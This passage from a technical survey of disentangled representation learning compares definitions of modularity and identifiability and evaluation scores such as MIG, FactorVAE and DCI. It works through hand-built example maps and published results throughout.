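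For the second condition, Zhang and Sugiyama fix the factor that a code should represent and pick the other factors by some rule, which may be random and may depend on the fixed factor. Whatever the rule, the other factors should tell us nothing more about the code. When the factors have finitely many values, the two conditions together amount to

p(z₁, z₂|y₁, y₂) = p(z₁|y₁)p(z₂|y₂).

This is the random counterpart of a product function. Zhang and Sugiyama also consider a stronger version, which requires component distributions such as p(z₁|y₁) to exist. They leave open whether the two versions are equivalent in general.

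If the factors are independent, averaging this equation over them gives q(z₁, z₂) = q(z₁)q(z₂), so a modular random encoder has zero total correlation. The rotated normal factors show that the converse is false.

### Recovering the factors up to a class of changes

Researchers in nonlinear ICA knew of a similar impossibility result from 1999. They responded by adding assumptions about the data and proving that a method recovers the true factors under those assumptions, and researchers in causal representation learning later did the same. Both groups call this guarantee identifiability.

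Exact recovery is too much to ask, since nothing in the images fixes the order of the factors or the units in which we measure them. Joshi and colleagues therefore define identifiability relative to a class of permitted changes. An encoder f identifies the factors up to a class G if f∘g belongs to G. Since f∘g is the factor-to-code map m, identifiability is a condition on the same map as modularity. Three classes are standard:

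| Class | Form of m | Example | Product function after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | each code is a multiple of a different factor | (−2y₂, 3y₁) | yes |
| Reordering and an invertible change of each factor | each code is a smooth invertible function of a different factor | (y₂ + y₂³, −y₁) | yes |
| Affine | m(y) = Ay + b, with A an invertible matrix | (y₁ − y₂, y₁ + y₂) | not in general |

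The class that allows an invertible change of each factor contains the maps that reorder and rescale. It is almost the same as the product-function definition. Suppose m(y₁, y₂) = (h₁(y₂), h₂(y₁)), where h₁ and h₂ are invertible. Swapping the two codes gives (h₂(y₁), h₁(y₂)), which is the product function h₂ × h₁ and is invertible because h₁ and h₂ are. Conversely, an invertible product function must have invertible components, and reordering its codes gives a member of the class if the components are smooth. The same argument works for any number of factors. Identifiability up to this class therefore means modularity and informativeness, with the codes in any order, plus smoothness.

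Affine identifiability is not a form of disentanglement. It preserves all the information, but each code may depend on every factor.

### Assumptions that rule out mixing

One kind of assumption involves an auxiliary variable that we observe with each image and that changes the distribution of the factors. Suppose two independent normal factors both have a variance of 1 by day, but by night the first has a variance of 4. Codes that rotate these factors by 45° are independent by day. By night their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and their correlation is 0.6, so their total correlation is 0.22 nats. Requiring the codes to be independent both by day and by night therefore excludes this rotation. Theorems of this kind need the distribution to vary in enough ways to exclude nonlinear mixtures as well. Joshi and colleagues list other theorems that use the order of observations in time or restrict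 the type of model.

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on sparsity. It studies systems that change over time, such as colliding objects, and treats parameters such as mass as the factors to recover. The sparsity assumption is that each parameter directly affects only some of the quantities in the system.

In the simplest example, the parameter θ₁ affects only the quantity x₁, and θ₂ affects only x₂. A model that learns the mixed codes (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and (θ₁ − θ₂)/2 needs both codes to predict each quantity, so it has four dependencies where the true system has two. Limiting the model to two dependencies rules out this mixture.

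But sparsity does not always help. Suppose θ₂ affects both x₁ and x₂. A model could then use θ₁ + θ₂ as its first code and θ₂ as its second. It would need both codes to predict x₁ but only the second to predict x₂, so it would have three dependencies, just like the true system. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, their method recovers all parameters, up to reordering and a smooth invertible change of each, if no parameter affects everything that another affects. Here θ₂ affects everything that θ₁ affects, so this guarantee does not apply.

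The rule is easier to satisfy when we look at particular moments. A ball's elasticity, for example, matters only during a collision. Two parameters that affect the same quantities over the whole course of events may affect different ones at some moment, which can be enough to separate them. In tests on four simulated systems, the method isolated parameters that other methods mixed.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the true system that we cannot check from the observations alone. If every parameter affects every quantity, looking for a sparse model gives us no reason to favour the true parameters.

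Interventions provide a third source of information. If we change one factor and record the scene before and after, only one code changes under a modular encoder, while two change under the encoder that rotates by 45°. Causal representation learning also requires the recovered factors to respond to interventions as causes and effects should.

### What pairs of images can guarantee

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu and colleagues worked out what such pairs can guarantee about consistency (a factor's own code does not change with the other factors) and restrictiveness (the other codes do not change with that factor).

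To test whether the colour code is consistent, we draw a colour, then draw two shapes from the distribution of shapes for that colour. The two resulting objects are in the same slice, and the code is consistent if the mean squared difference between their colour codes is zero. Shu and colleagues turn this difference into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the mean squared difference for two objects drawn at random from the whole dataset, then subtracting the result from 1.

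We correct the mean-square product distance for scale by expressing it as a share of the variance, and the score is one minus that share. Under the map m, the colour code therefore scores 0.8 and the shape code 0.2. Consistency for every factor is therefore the same as modularity, and it can hold exactly even if the factors are correlated.

Shu and colleagues consider three kinds of extra data:

- labels for some of the factors
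- pairs of images that share the value of a known factor
- pairs with a label for which image has the larger value of a factor.

They train a generative model, which produces images from codes, until its output has the same distribution as this data. If the data consists of pairs of images that share a colour, for example, the pairs that the model generates with a fixed colour code must have the same distribution as those pairs. They prove that an exact match, with any of the three kinds of data, guarantees consistency for the factor in question.

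Training on pairs that share a factor's value does not guarantee restrictiveness. Suppose size and shape are independent, with two equally likely values each. A model could use its first code as the size and draw a square when its two codes are equal and the other shape when they differ. Pairs with the same first code would then have the same size and independent shapes, just like the real pairs, but changing the first code alone would change both size and shape. Restrictiveness requires other data, such as pairs in which only the size differs.

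Shu and colleagues also give rules for combining guarantees. If the codes for colour and size are jointly consistent, and so are those for size and shape, then the size code is consistent by itself. This holds only if we can move between factor combinations by changing one group of factors at a time. Consistency for every factor gives full disentanglement. Because the model must also reproduce the full distribution of images, its codes cannot lose information, so each code again recovers its factor up to an invertible function.

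In Shu and colleagues' experiments on five image datasets, networks trained with pairs for every factor consistently had high disentanglement scores. Consistency and restrictiveness were also strongly correlated among 864 networks trained on a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, although each network's training data targeted only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation, which their theory does not predict, to the networks' inductive biases. They suspect that it led other researchers to believe that pairs with a shared factor are enough to disentangle that factor.

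### Scores for recovery

Researchers check identifiability theorems on synthetic data with known factors. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). We compute the absolute correlation between every code and every factor, match each factor to a different code so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible, and average over the matched pairs. For n factors and n codes,

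MCC = maximum over orders π of (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(z_π(i), yᵢ)|.

One version uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which reaches 1 only for a linear relationship. The other uses the rank (Spearman) correlation, which reaches 1 whenever the code always rises or always falls as the factor increases.

Linear R² is the share of each factor's variance that a linear regression on all the codes explains, averaged over the factors. It equals 1 if every factor is a linear function of the codes plus a constant, so it suits affine identifiability. The scores for two independent standard normal factors are as follows.

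| Codes | Pearson MCC | Spearman MCC | Linear R² | Product function after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2y₂, 3y₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (y₁³, y₂³) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | yes |
| rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | no |

Although the cubed factors are a product function, their Pearson MCC is only slightly higher than that of the rotated factors, and their linear R² is lower. In this example, only the Spearman version of MCC clearly distinguishes the product functions from the mixture. Either version can mislead when the factors are correlated, or when there are many codes or few samples.

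Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. MCC appeared in 25 of them and R² in nine. A perfect linear R² means that the factors are a linear function of the codes, but each code may still mix several factors.

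## Disentanglement as what can be predicted from each code

Linear R² measures how well a simple model predicts the factors from the codes. Many researchers also use prediction to measure disentanglement. We can't write down the map m for a trained network to check whether it is a product function. We have only a sample of images with known factor values and their codes, from which we can estimate how well each code predicts each factor.

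Eastwood and Williams argue for doing this with a trained regressor, because it needs only one labelled dataset and measures several properties at once. An earlier score required new images with one factor held fixed, a requirement they call "unnecessarily cumbersome".

Ridgeway and Mozer want a simple classifier to be able to read the factors from the codes. They compare two representations that each carry one bit of information about a binary factor, but a straight line separates the factor's two values in only one of them. They consider that one the better representation of the factor because reading it takes less computation.

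### Guessing which factor stayed fixed

The earlier score comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. It works as follows:

1. Choose one of the K factors at random.
2. Generate two images that share the value of this factor and differ at random in the others. Encode both and take the absolute difference in each code.
3. Repeat step 2 for L pairs and average the differences.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from these averages which factor the pairs shared.

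The score is the classifier's accuracy. If an encoder is modular, the shared factor's code has an average difference of zero, which makes the factor easy to identify. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do nonlinear disentangling itself.

In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih found three weaknesses in the classifier-based β-VAE metric. The score depends on how the classifier is trained, and it kept improving with more training steps. A linear classifier can also succeed when each factor corresponds to a combination of codes. Most seriously, an encoder can ignore one factor and still score 100 per cent, because the classifier learns to predict the missing factor whenever the codes for all the other factors differ. They show a β-VAE that ignores orientation and gets a perfect score.

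The map m from the running example shows the second weakness. With many pairs, its average differences are close to (1, 1) when the pairs share a colour and (2, 2) when they share a shape. A linear classifier can easily separate these two cases, so m scores 1 although both of its codes mix colour and shape.

Kim and Mnih's replacement, the FactorVAE score, fixes one factor in a whole batch of images, divides each code by its standard deviation over the full dataset, and finds the code with the lowest variance in the batch. Each batch gives one vote, which pairs the index of that code with the fixed factor. If Vⱼₖ is the number of votes that pair code j with factor k, and M is the total, then

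FactorVAE score = (1/M) Σⱼ maxₖ Vⱼₖ.

This score is the accuracy of a rule that assigns each code to the factor it most often accompanies. It needs no training and takes seconds, whereas the β-VAE score took about half an hour. The two codes of m differ only by a constant, so they always have the same variance. The rule therefore cannot distinguish colour from shape, and its accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

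Both scores require images in which one factor is fixed at any chosen value while the others vary freely. Kim and Mnih say that their score does not suit factors that depend on each other.

### Scores based on mutual information

Chen and colleagues object that classifier-based scores tend to be ad hoc, and measure mutual information directly. Let I(zⱼ; yₖ) be the mutual information between code j and factor k, and let H(yₖ) be the entropy of the factor, which is its total uncertainty. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two codes that carry the most information about each factor:

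MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [largest I(zⱼ; yₖ) − second-largest I(zⱼ; yₖ)] / H(yₖ).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second code's information about the factor for two reasons. When an encoder rotates the factors, several codes carry similar amounts of information about each factor, so the gap is small. They also argue that if one code reliably represents a factor, no other code needs to carry information about it.

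The MIG is 1 for the modular map m′ and 0 for m, since either code of m alone determines both colour and shape. But if we keep the first code of m and replace the second with a constant, the first code carries all the information about both factors and the second carries none, so the MIG is 1 even though the encoder separates nothing. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem in data on simple two-dimensional movements, where strong penalties during training pushed all the factors into one code.

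The MIG looks at one factor at a time and compares codes. Ridgeway and Mozer look at one code at a time and compare factors. If θⱼ is the largest mutual information that code j has with any factor, its modularity score is

1 − Σ I(zⱼ; yₖ)² / (θⱼ²(K − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. A code that carries information about only one factor scores 1, and a code that carries equal amounts about all of them scores 0. The overall score is the mean over codes.

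Modularity doesn't tell us whether the codes cover every factor, so Ridgeway and Mozer report explicitness separately. For each value of each factor, such as red, they train a logistic regression on all the codes to distinguish images with that value from the rest. They compute the area under each classifier's ROC curve and average it over values and factors. For red, this area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random red image above a random image of another colour. On pictures of video-game characters, raising the penalty β in β-VAE improved modularity but reduced explicitness, a trade-off that a single combined score could have hidden.

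### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams call their three scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI. They train a regressor, now usually called a probe, to predict each factor from all the codes. They use it to build a matrix R, where Rⱼₖ is the importance of code j for predicting factor k. With lasso, a linear regression that favours few nonzero weights, the importance is the absolute weight. With a random forest, an average of many decision trees, the importance is the share of splits that use the code.

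To score code j for disentanglement, we divide row j of R by its sum to get proportions Pⱼₖ, and compute

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ.

This is one minus the entropy of the row, with logarithms to base K so that the entropy is at most 1. The overall score D is a weighted average of the Dⱼ, with each code weighted by its share of the total importance, so unused codes have little effect. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of codes as the base, and takes an unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is the probe's prediction error.

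Suppose there are two codes and two factors, and the importances are as follows.

| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| First code | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second code | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The entropy of each row is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72, so each code scores 0.28. The weights are equal, so the overall disentanglement is also 0.28. Completeness is 0.28 as well, since the columns contain the same numbers.

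The entropy formula gives this low score even though each code mainly encodes one factor. Other formulas give much higher scores for the same proportions. One is InfoM, part of the InfoMEC set of scores that Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) uses InfoMEC. InfoM divides the mutual information between each code and factor by the factor's entropy, finds the largest factor's share of each code's total, and rescales the average share so that an even split gives 0. The table applies all three formulas to codes that divide between two factors in the same proportions.

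| Main factor, other factor | Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity | InfoM | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

In practice the proportions would differ too, because DCI uses importances and the other two use mutual information. Either way, a disentanglement of 0.7 and a modularity of 0.9 can't be compared directly.

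### What the scores measure and how we estimate them

| Score | Property it is meant to capture | Main choices in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | modularity | classifier training, pairs per average |
| FactorVAE score | modularity | images per batch, number of votes |
| MIG | compactness and modularity; also needs informative codes | number of bins, mean or sampled codes |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity | modularity | number of bins |
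| Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness | informativeness, with a simple readout | classifier |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | probe, measure of importance |
| DCI completeness | compactness | probe, measure of importance |
| DCI informativeness | informativeness | probe |

Ridgeway and Mozer also list compactness among the aims of Kim and Mnih's score, but the majority vote doesn't enforce compactness because several codes can be assigned to the same factor.

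The choice of probe can change the results a great deal. On Eastwood and Williams's teapot images, β-VAE scored 0.66 for disentanglement with lasso and 0.90 with a random forest. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.67 and 0.86, so the probe also changed which method ranked higher. Eastwood and colleagues later scored the raw pixels of MPI3D, treating each pixel as a code. The pixels scored 0.22 for disentanglement with a small neural network and 0.84 with a random forest, compared with only 0.39 for β-VAE with the forest.

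DCI measures which factors the probe uses a code to predict, whereas modularity concerns which factors the code depends on. Raw pixels are not considered disentangled, but a pixel that helps to predict only the background colour gets a perfect DCI score, even if its value also depends on the robot arm, which sometimes covers it.

For scores based on mutual information, researchers must instead choose how to estimate the information in a continuous code. They usually sort its values into bins of equal width and count the values in each bin. Ridgeway and Mozer use 20 bins. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 20 for one dataset and 50 for another.

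Two bins group the first code of m's values 1 with 3 and 5 with 7, so the code seems to carry information only about colour. The same happens to the second code, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity is 1. With four bins, each value has its own bin, both codes carry one bit about each factor, and modularity is 0. With too many bins and few images, every image can fall into a bin of its own, and each code then seems to determine every factor.

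The InfoM scores that Gupta and colleagues report change with the number of bins. A β-VAE with β = 10 trained on dSprites scored 0.82 with 10 bins and 0.71 with 50. The ranking of two networks also changed. The network with β = 15 scored higher than the one with β = 3 with 10 bins (0.84 against 0.82), but slightly lower with 20 or 50.

For a variational autoencoder, we must also choose between each image's mean code and a code sampled from its distribution. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), the MIG falls when sampled codes replace the means, because sampling adds noise. That paper shows that researchers still use the scores from 2018, and *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) also describes disentanglement through the three DCI properties. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*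 computes DCI with gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another, so papers that report "DCI" may have used different probes.

### The dispute over compactness

The MIG and DCI completeness can reach 1 only if each factor is encoded in a single code. Neither the symmetry-based definition nor Zhang and Sugiyama's requires this.

Suppose an encoder represents colour by one number and orientation by the pair (sin θ, cos θ). The encoder loses no information, and it is a product function if we treat the pair as one code. But if all angles are equally likely, the sine and the cosine carry equal information about the angle, so the gap for orientation is zero and the MIG cannot exceed 0.5. If a probe uses the sine and the cosine equally, completeness for orientation is 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37, while disentanglement is still 1.

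Ridgeway and Mozer accept that compact codes are easier to interpret. But besides giving the example of the angle, they argue that requiring compactness can hinder training. A network that must find a minimal code has few good solutions and can get stuck in a poor one, while allowing redundancy gives it many equivalent solutions.

Eastwood and Williams include completeness in their framework but say that one cannot expect a standard network to represent a circular factor in one code. One such factor in their teapot images is the azimuth, the direction the teapot faces. With a random forest as the probe, β-VAE's completeness was 0.90 to 0.97 for the three colour factors but 0.28 for the azimuth. With ten codes, even an ideal sine and cosine pair would score only 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70. The scoring method therefore explains part of the shortfall, but β-VAE also spread the azimuth over more codes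 than it needed. InfoGAN, a generative network that learns codes recoverable from its images, scored 0.59. Two of its codes resembled the sine and cosine of the azimuth, and a third resembled a step function.

The conflict largely disappears if we group the numbers that represent one factor before we compute a score. Chen and colleagues point out that the MIG also applies to vector codes if we can estimate their mutual information with the factors. Without grouping, completeness is useful to someone who wants one control per factor, but a low value is not evidence that the factors are mixed.

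### Why a hue does not fit in one number

Hue is circular: red leads through yellow, green and blue back to red. No continuous function can give every hue a different number. To prove this, let h(θ) be the number for the hue at angle θ, and define

k(θ) = h(θ) − h(θ + 180°).

Adding 180° to θ swaps the two terms, so k(θ + 180°) = −k(θ). If k is positive at one of these angles, it is negative at the other, and since k is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. The hue at that angle and the hue opposite it have the same number.

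Standard neural networks are continuous, and an image changes continuously around the hue circle, so a single real-valued code cannot be fully informative about hue. A network could come close with a code that rises steadily over almost the whole circle and returns steeply over a narrow band of hues. It could also split hue between two codes. The strict impossibility does not apply to factors with finitely many values, because the code can jump between the last value and the first.

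Gupta and colleagues tested this on 100,000 images of an object whose hue and size vary continuously. The most informative code in their β-VAE reached its extremes at two roughly opposite hues and took each value in between twice, once on each side of the hue circle. Folding the circle in half loses one bit, so the code would keep 70 per cent of the information about hue if we sort hues into ten equal bins, and 77 per cent with twenty. The measured figure was 67 per cent, and a second code carried 58 per cent.

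The problem hardly affected the modularity score, InfoM, which was 0.98 at β = 0.3 with 10 bins because each code carried information about only one factor. The compactness score, InfoC, was 0.63 and stayed near that over a wide range of β, which suggests that tuning cannot remove the problem. Low compactness here correctly indicates that no single number encodes the hue, but it doesn't make the representation less modular.

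Their alternative, FactoMap, replaces the number line with a lattice of 800 prototype images, with one axis for each factor. The code for an image is the position of the closest prototype. Training makes the prototype closest to each image, and that prototype's neighbours, more like the image, so neighbouring positions come to hold similar images. The hues just before and just after red ended up 39 steps apart on a line of 40 prototypes, but 1 step apart on a ring, where the hue axis wraps around. The position on the hue axis carried 89 per cent of the information about hue, although FactoMap did worse than β-VAE on size (78 against 87 per cent).

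The relative effect of hue and size on the image also depends on the object's size s. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the squared distance between images grows with the object's area, and the distance grows in proportion to s. Changing the size alters only a band along the edge, so the distance grows roughly as √s. The ratio of the two effects is then proportional to √s, and no fixed choice of units for hue and size can make it constant. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried a lattice shaped like a cone with its tip cut off, on which the hue circle is longer for larger objects. It scored better than a cylinder or a flat grid.

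Even so, m can be a product function, because an encoder can still represent hue by a point on a circle and size by a number. The uneven rates rule out only a product function that also preserves the distances between images. FactoMap's advantage depends on the designer supplying the shape of the lattice. Gupta and colleagues tested FactoMap with only two factors.

Orientation in dSprites is harder still. A square looks the same after a 90° turn and an ellipse after 180°, so the number of distinct orientations depends on the shape, and the distinguishable combinations of factor values do not form a full Cartesian product. The β-VAE with β = 10 had an average InfoM of 0.82 and an average InfoC of 0.88 on the whole dataset, but these averages hid the loss of orientation. When Gupta and colleagues varied only size and orientation, the one code that remained active represented size.

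### How easy the codes are to use

DCI informativeness mixes two questions: whether the codes contain a factor, and whether the chosen probe can extract it. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood and colleagues separate them by training probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper decision trees, and plotting the error against capacity. The lowest error gives informativeness. The area A between the curve and this lowest error gives explicitness:

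E = 1 − A / (½ × range of capacities × (baseline error − best possible error)).

The baseline is the error of a probe that ignores the codes. If the simplest probe reaches the lowest error, A is zero and E is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from the baseline to its lowest value, E is 0.

We can predict each factor from the codes of m with decision trees of depth 1 to 5. A tree of depth 1, which makes a single split, predicts colour without error, so E is 1 for colour. For shape, the best single split gets one object in four wrong, and a tree of depth 2 makes no errors. The area under the error curve for shape is therefore ½ × (0.25 + 0) = 0.125. Guessing has an error of 0.5, so the divisor is ½ × 4 × 0.5 = 1 and E is 1 − 0.125/1 = 0.875 for shape. Under m′, E is 1 for both factors.

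A representation can have an explicitness of 1 and a disentanglement of 0. In the ideal case, this happens when each code is a different linear mixture of the factors, every factor is spread evenly over the codes, and the probe starts from a linear model. Completeness is then 0 and informativeness is 1. On MPI3D, such mixtures had an explicitness of 1.0 with neural network probes but 0.72 with random forests, whose trees split on one code at a time.

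Eastwood and colleagues then compared 30 representations on 14 tasks, and found that explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance when both were measured with neural networks. Disentanglement and completeness correlated with performance much more weakly. This supports explicitness as a measure of convenience, but the tasks strongly favoured it because they involved predicting weighted sums or thresholds of the same factors with simple probes.

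The S in the name stands for size, the number of factors divided by the number of codes. Larger representations tend to be easier to use. On MPI3D, explicitness rose from 0.72 for an autoencoder with 10 codes to 0.93 for one with 500, so explicitness and size need to be read together.

*DCI-ES* also connects prediction to identifiability. Suppose there are as many codes as factors, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1. With a linear probe and suitable importances, the standardised codes equal the standardised factors up to order and sign. With a nonlinear probe, the codes equal the factors up to order and an invertible transformation of each, but only if the probe is invertible and differentiable, and only if it ignores a code when the importance is zero.

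The map m shows why these conditions matter. With its modular decoder as the probe, all three scores are 1, although m is not a product function. The decoder is not invertible, because it maps both 1 and 3 to red.

### Information spread over several codes

A table of mutual information between single codes and single factors can miss mixing that involves several codes. Suppose colour and shape are independent, with two equally likely values each. The first code gives the colour, the second gives the shape, and the third is 1 for red squares and blue circles and 0 for the other two objects. The third code depends on both factors but carries no information about either one alone. The MIG is therefore 1, the same as it would be without the third code.

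To handle such cases, Tokui and Sato proposed a score in 2022 based on partial information decomposition. This divides the information that two sources, A and B, carry about a factor y into four parts: redundant information, which either source provides; information unique to A; information unique to B; and synergy, which only the two together provide. The parts satisfy

I(A; y) = redundant + unique to A

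I(B; y) = redundant + unique to B

I(A, B; y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergy.

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so a full decomposition needs another definition. But subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the information unique to A is at least I(A; y) − I(B; y). We can apply this bound with A as one code and B as all the others together, whereas the MIG subtracts only the information in the second-best single code.

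In the example, let A be the first code and y the colour. The second and third codes together also determine the colour, so both sources carry one bit and the lower bound is zero. The decomposition is fully determined here, and the whole bit is redundant. A score based on unique information therefore falls from 1 to 0 when we add the third code. Adding an exact copy of the colour code would lower the score in the same way, although such a copy is harmless under Zhang and Sugiyama's definition. The method detects mixing that the MIG misses, but it also penalises representations that are not compact.

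Researchers proposed scores based on Fisher information in 2025. Fisher information measures how sharply a distribution responds to a small change in a parameter. If a code equals mⱼ(y) plus normal noise of variance σ², its Fisher information about factor k is (∂mⱼ/∂yₖ)²/σ². The derivative holds the other factors fixed, so it can reveal a dependence that averages out in the mutual information. In a modular encoder, each code has zero Fisher information about every factor but one. Computing Fisher information requires no bins, but it applies only to continuous factors, and its value depends on their units.

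## Whether the scores in common use detect a product function

A high disentanglement score does not guarantee that each code depends on only one factor, although researchers usually take it as evidence of this. In the running example, the map m mixes colour and shape in both codes and still gets a β-VAE score of 1. We can't tell from one counterexample which scores are generally trustworthy, or what kinds of mixing they miss.

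### Testing scores on maps written by hand

In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) required a metric to give high scores to representations that are disentangled by definition and low scores to those that are not. Most of the metrics they examined failed. They concluded that the metrics reflect different characteristics of disentanglement, so researchers should choose a metric based on the characteristic they want to measure.

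Carbonneau and colleagues first trained β-VAEs with 36 different settings on each of two image datasets and ranked the networks by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were nearly the reverse of others. We can't determine from these rankings which score is right, because nobody knows exactly how the codes of a trained network depend on the factors.

They therefore wrote the factor-to-code map as a formula, without images or networks. They then sampled factor values, applied the formula and scored the resulting codes. If a map that is modular by construction gets a low score, the cause must be the score itself, the program that computes it or the tester's definition of "modular", not the dataset or the training.

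In one test, eight factors produced eight codes, each equal to (1 − α) times its own factor plus α times a neighbouring factor. At α = 0.5, where every code mixes two factors equally, the β-VAE score was still perfect because its classifier can recognise each factor by a different pair of codes. Several scores based on mutual information fell to zero, so they could not distinguish codes that mix two factors from codes that mix all eight. The DCI scores fell gradually without reaching zero. Carbonneau and colleagues recommended DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice.

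In *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) tested extreme cases, such as a map that is informative and compact but not modular. On that map, the FactorVAE score was 0.67, Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity was 0.75 and DCI disentanglement was 0.57. Julka and colleagues consider these scores too high.

The formulas give almost exactly these values for three factors and two codes if one code carries two factors equally and the other carries the third. Ridgeway and Mozer's score is then the average of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75. DCI scores the mixed code 0.37 and the pure code 1, and weights them by two thirds and one third, which gives 0.58. On this reading the scores are defensible, since one of the two codes is pure and none of the scores is perfect.

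### Ten maps with known answers

Zhang and Sugiyama also applied the older scores to their hand-built encoders. In the table, y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three factors, each ranging from 0 to 1. Inner brackets enclose the numbers of a single code. The radius and variance columns are distance metrics, and a score of 1 is perfect in every column.

| Map | Codes | Modular | Radius | Variance | β-VAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
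|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | two rounds of rotating and exponentiating | no | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Rotated | a random rotation of the factors | no | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Duplicated | ((y₁, y₂, y₃), (y₁, y₂, y₃), y₃) | no | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complement | ((y₂, y₃), (y₁, y₃), (y₁, y₂)) | no | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
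| Reordered | (y₂, y₃, y₁) | no | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundant | ((y₁, −y₁), y₂, y₃) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shrunk | (0.01y₁, 0.01y₂, 0.01y₃) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared | (y₁², y₂², y₃²) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Constant | (0, 0, 0) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | numbers unrelated to the factors | no | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

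The distance metrics give 1.00 to every modular map and less to every other map, as their theorem guarantees. The four older scores all give 1.00 to the duplicated codes, which are not modular because the first two codes each contain every factor. MIG and DCI also give zero to the constant encoder, even though it is modular.

An imperfect distance score is harder to interpret. The variance metric depends on the scale of the codes, so it gives the entangled map 0.96 even though every code depends on all three factors. DCI disentanglement gives the same map 0.28, which shows the mixing much more clearly. The β-VAE score is the least reliable on maps that mix the factors, giving 0.89 to the entangled codes and 0.96 to the rotated ones.

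### What counts as one code

The reordered codes get low distance scores only because Zhang and Sugiyama fixed the order in advance. Someone whose program reads colour from the first code would want to know about the reordering. For anyone else, the low scores are a fault of the new metrics, and searching for the best assignment of codes to factors corrects it.

The duplicated and complement codes raise a similar problem. Each of the seven numbers in the duplicated codes equals a single factor. The map fails to be modular only because the definition treats the first three numbers as one code and the next three as another. If we instead group the numbers by factor (two copies of y₁, two of y₂ and three of y₃), the map becomes modular. We can regroup the complement codes in the same way.

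DCI disentanglement is computed separately for each number in the representation, so 1.00 is correct for what it measures. Its companion score, completeness, confirms that Zhang and Sugiyama's program treated the numbers individually. The published completeness is 0.59, close to the 0.57 that the seven duplicated numbers would get from a probe that used all copies equally.

We can also compute DCI disentanglement for whole codes by adding up the importances of the numbers in each code. If the predictor uses all copies equally, the duplicated codes would score 0.12 and the complement codes 0.37, while the reordered codes would still score 1.00. Scores based on prediction can therefore detect these failures too, once we specify which numbers belong together.

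In all three rows where DCI gives 1.00 to a map listed as non-modular, the cause is the grouping or order of the numbers. Of the ten maps, none that mixes factors within a single number gets a perfect DCI score.

Two columns of the table also seem to reflect the program more than the published scores. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score assigns each code to the factor with the most votes. With three equally frequent factors, this rule is right at least a third of the time, so it can't produce the 0.00 in the table. The published values for the last eight maps are what one would get by checking whether the least variable number is in the same position as the fixed factor. For example, the redundant codes get 0.33 because the extra copy of y₁ moves y₂ and y₃ one place along. With the majority vote, the reordered, complement and redundant codes should all score 1.

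The claim that the MIG cannot detect duplicated codes is probably wrong. The MIG subtracts the second-best code's information about a factor from the best code's, so an exact copy should reduce the score to zero, and Carbonneau and colleagues did get 0.0 for copied codes. The 1.00 in the table's MIG column would fit MIG-sup, a variant that compares the two factors each code is most informative about and that gave copied codes 1.0 in the same test.

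A metric could be still more tolerant and accept rotated codes. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that rotating a perfectly disentangled representation leaves the factors independent, and that a good metric should find the right "point-of-view" before scoring it. Higgins and colleagues' symmetry-based definition also accepts rotated codes. By that standard, DCI's score of 0.40 for the rotated codes is too low. Most users will still want the lower score, because they cannot read one factor from one code without first undoing the rotation.

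### The constant encoder

The constant encoder is modular but useless. Zero is a reasonable score for it if we want one number to summarise usefulness, but DCI disentanglement doesn't consistently measure usefulness either.

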